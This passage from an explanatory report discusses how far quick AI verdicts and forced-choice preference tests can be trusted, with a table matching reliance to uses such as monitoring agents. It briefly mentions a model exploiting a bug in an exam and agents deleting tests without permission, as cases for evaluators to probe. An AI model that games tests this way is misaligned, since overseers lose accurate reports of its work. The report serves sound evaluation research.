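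Where informed people disagree, the 71% is only an estimate of what these auditors would pass. A second group might pass 65% of the same 300 answers, which would make the corrected figure 61%. Averaging 71% and 61% would give 66%, a standard that neither group holds, so it is better to report both. Similar totals don't prove agreement, since two auditors could each pass 75% of the answers and still differ on as many as half of them. An audit of contested cases therefore needs at least two people judging each case and a count of how often they differ.

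### Do quick choices reveal a model's values?

Researchers also use unreflective verdicts as evidence about the model that gives them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of statements describing possible outcomes, and found the choices orderly enough to fit a utility function. Such a function gives every outcome a number, and the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Their version also allows for wavering. If outcome *A* has an average utility of *μ* with subscript *A* and a spread of *σ* with the same subscript, then

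$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the bell curve. To see what this requires, set the denominator to 1 for every pair. A model that chooses *A* over *B* in 84% of trials then puts them one unit apart. If it also chooses *B* over *C* in 84% of trials, it should choose *A* over *C* in about 98%. If it does so in only 60%, a function of this kind doesn't describe its choices. Among the published results was that GPT-4o's choices implied different values for human lives in different countries.

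Lazar defends repeated forced choices over asking a model to rate outcomes directly. Models give some numbers more often because those numbers are common in the training data, and repeated forced choices produce a sliding scale without asking the model for a number. Lazar's group later tested the same kind of choices with ladders of statements and found less coherence.

The main objection is that the answers can shift with the format. Oh and Demberg found such shifts on moral dilemmas when they changed only the labels on the options. Showing each pair in both orders helps, but pooling the results can hide an order bias. A model that always picks the first option will choose *A* in half of the trials, and so will look indifferent. One that picks *A* every time it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second will score 60%, the same as a model with a mild preference for *A* and no order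 bias. Evaluators should therefore report the two orders separately.

Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference that it mostly lacks. If a model would answer "no preference" 90% of the time and choose *A* in 70% of the remaining cases, a forced choice might show a 70% preference for *A*. Evaluators can check for this by adding a neutral option, but the check isn't decisive, because the models in the kidney experiments rarely chose the coin flip even where people did.

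Even a preference that stayed the same under every change of format might not predict what the model does. Lazar stresses that nobody should expect a model's actual choices to match its stated ones in these experiments. If asked, GPT-5.6 Sol would very probably say that exploiting a bug in an exam is wrong, but METR could not have learned from that answer how often the model exploited one.

Forced choices are better used as a quick way to find what to test, with the model's conduct in those tests providing the evidence about its values. If a model answers that agents should never delete tests without permission, an evaluator can give it a coding task with a faulty test and see what it does. If its choices favour lives in one country, the evaluator can have it allocate emergency supplies in a simulation, changing only the country between runs.

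### Matching reliance to the use

An overseer can rely more on a quick verdict when an error is easy to reverse and people can check a sample of similar cases. The table shows how this applies to the uses above.

| Use of the verdict | Checks it needs | Reliance it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Grading answers that people can verify | Known cases for the same task, and a random human audit | Compare models when the gap is larger than the grader's likely error |
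| Rewards in training | The same checks, repeated as the model changes, with extra attention to the highest-scoring answers | Use while the judge's marks and human marks still rise together |
| Monitoring agents | Planted misconduct, and human review of some actions that passed | Block or escalate an action, but don't treat a pass as proof of good conduct |
| Measuring a trend, such as AI's share of research | The same rater throughout, blind human ratings, and results under other classifications | Trust a large change more than the exact level |
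| Judging a novel case | Edited versions of the case, and a person who can find missing facts | Treat the verdict as a lead for the person who decides |
| Judging a contested case | Several informed reviewers, with their disagreement on record | Let it inform the decision, but leave the decision to someone accountable |
| Studying a model's values | Several formats, both orders, a neutral option, and tests of conduct | Treat the answers as hypotheses about what the model will do |
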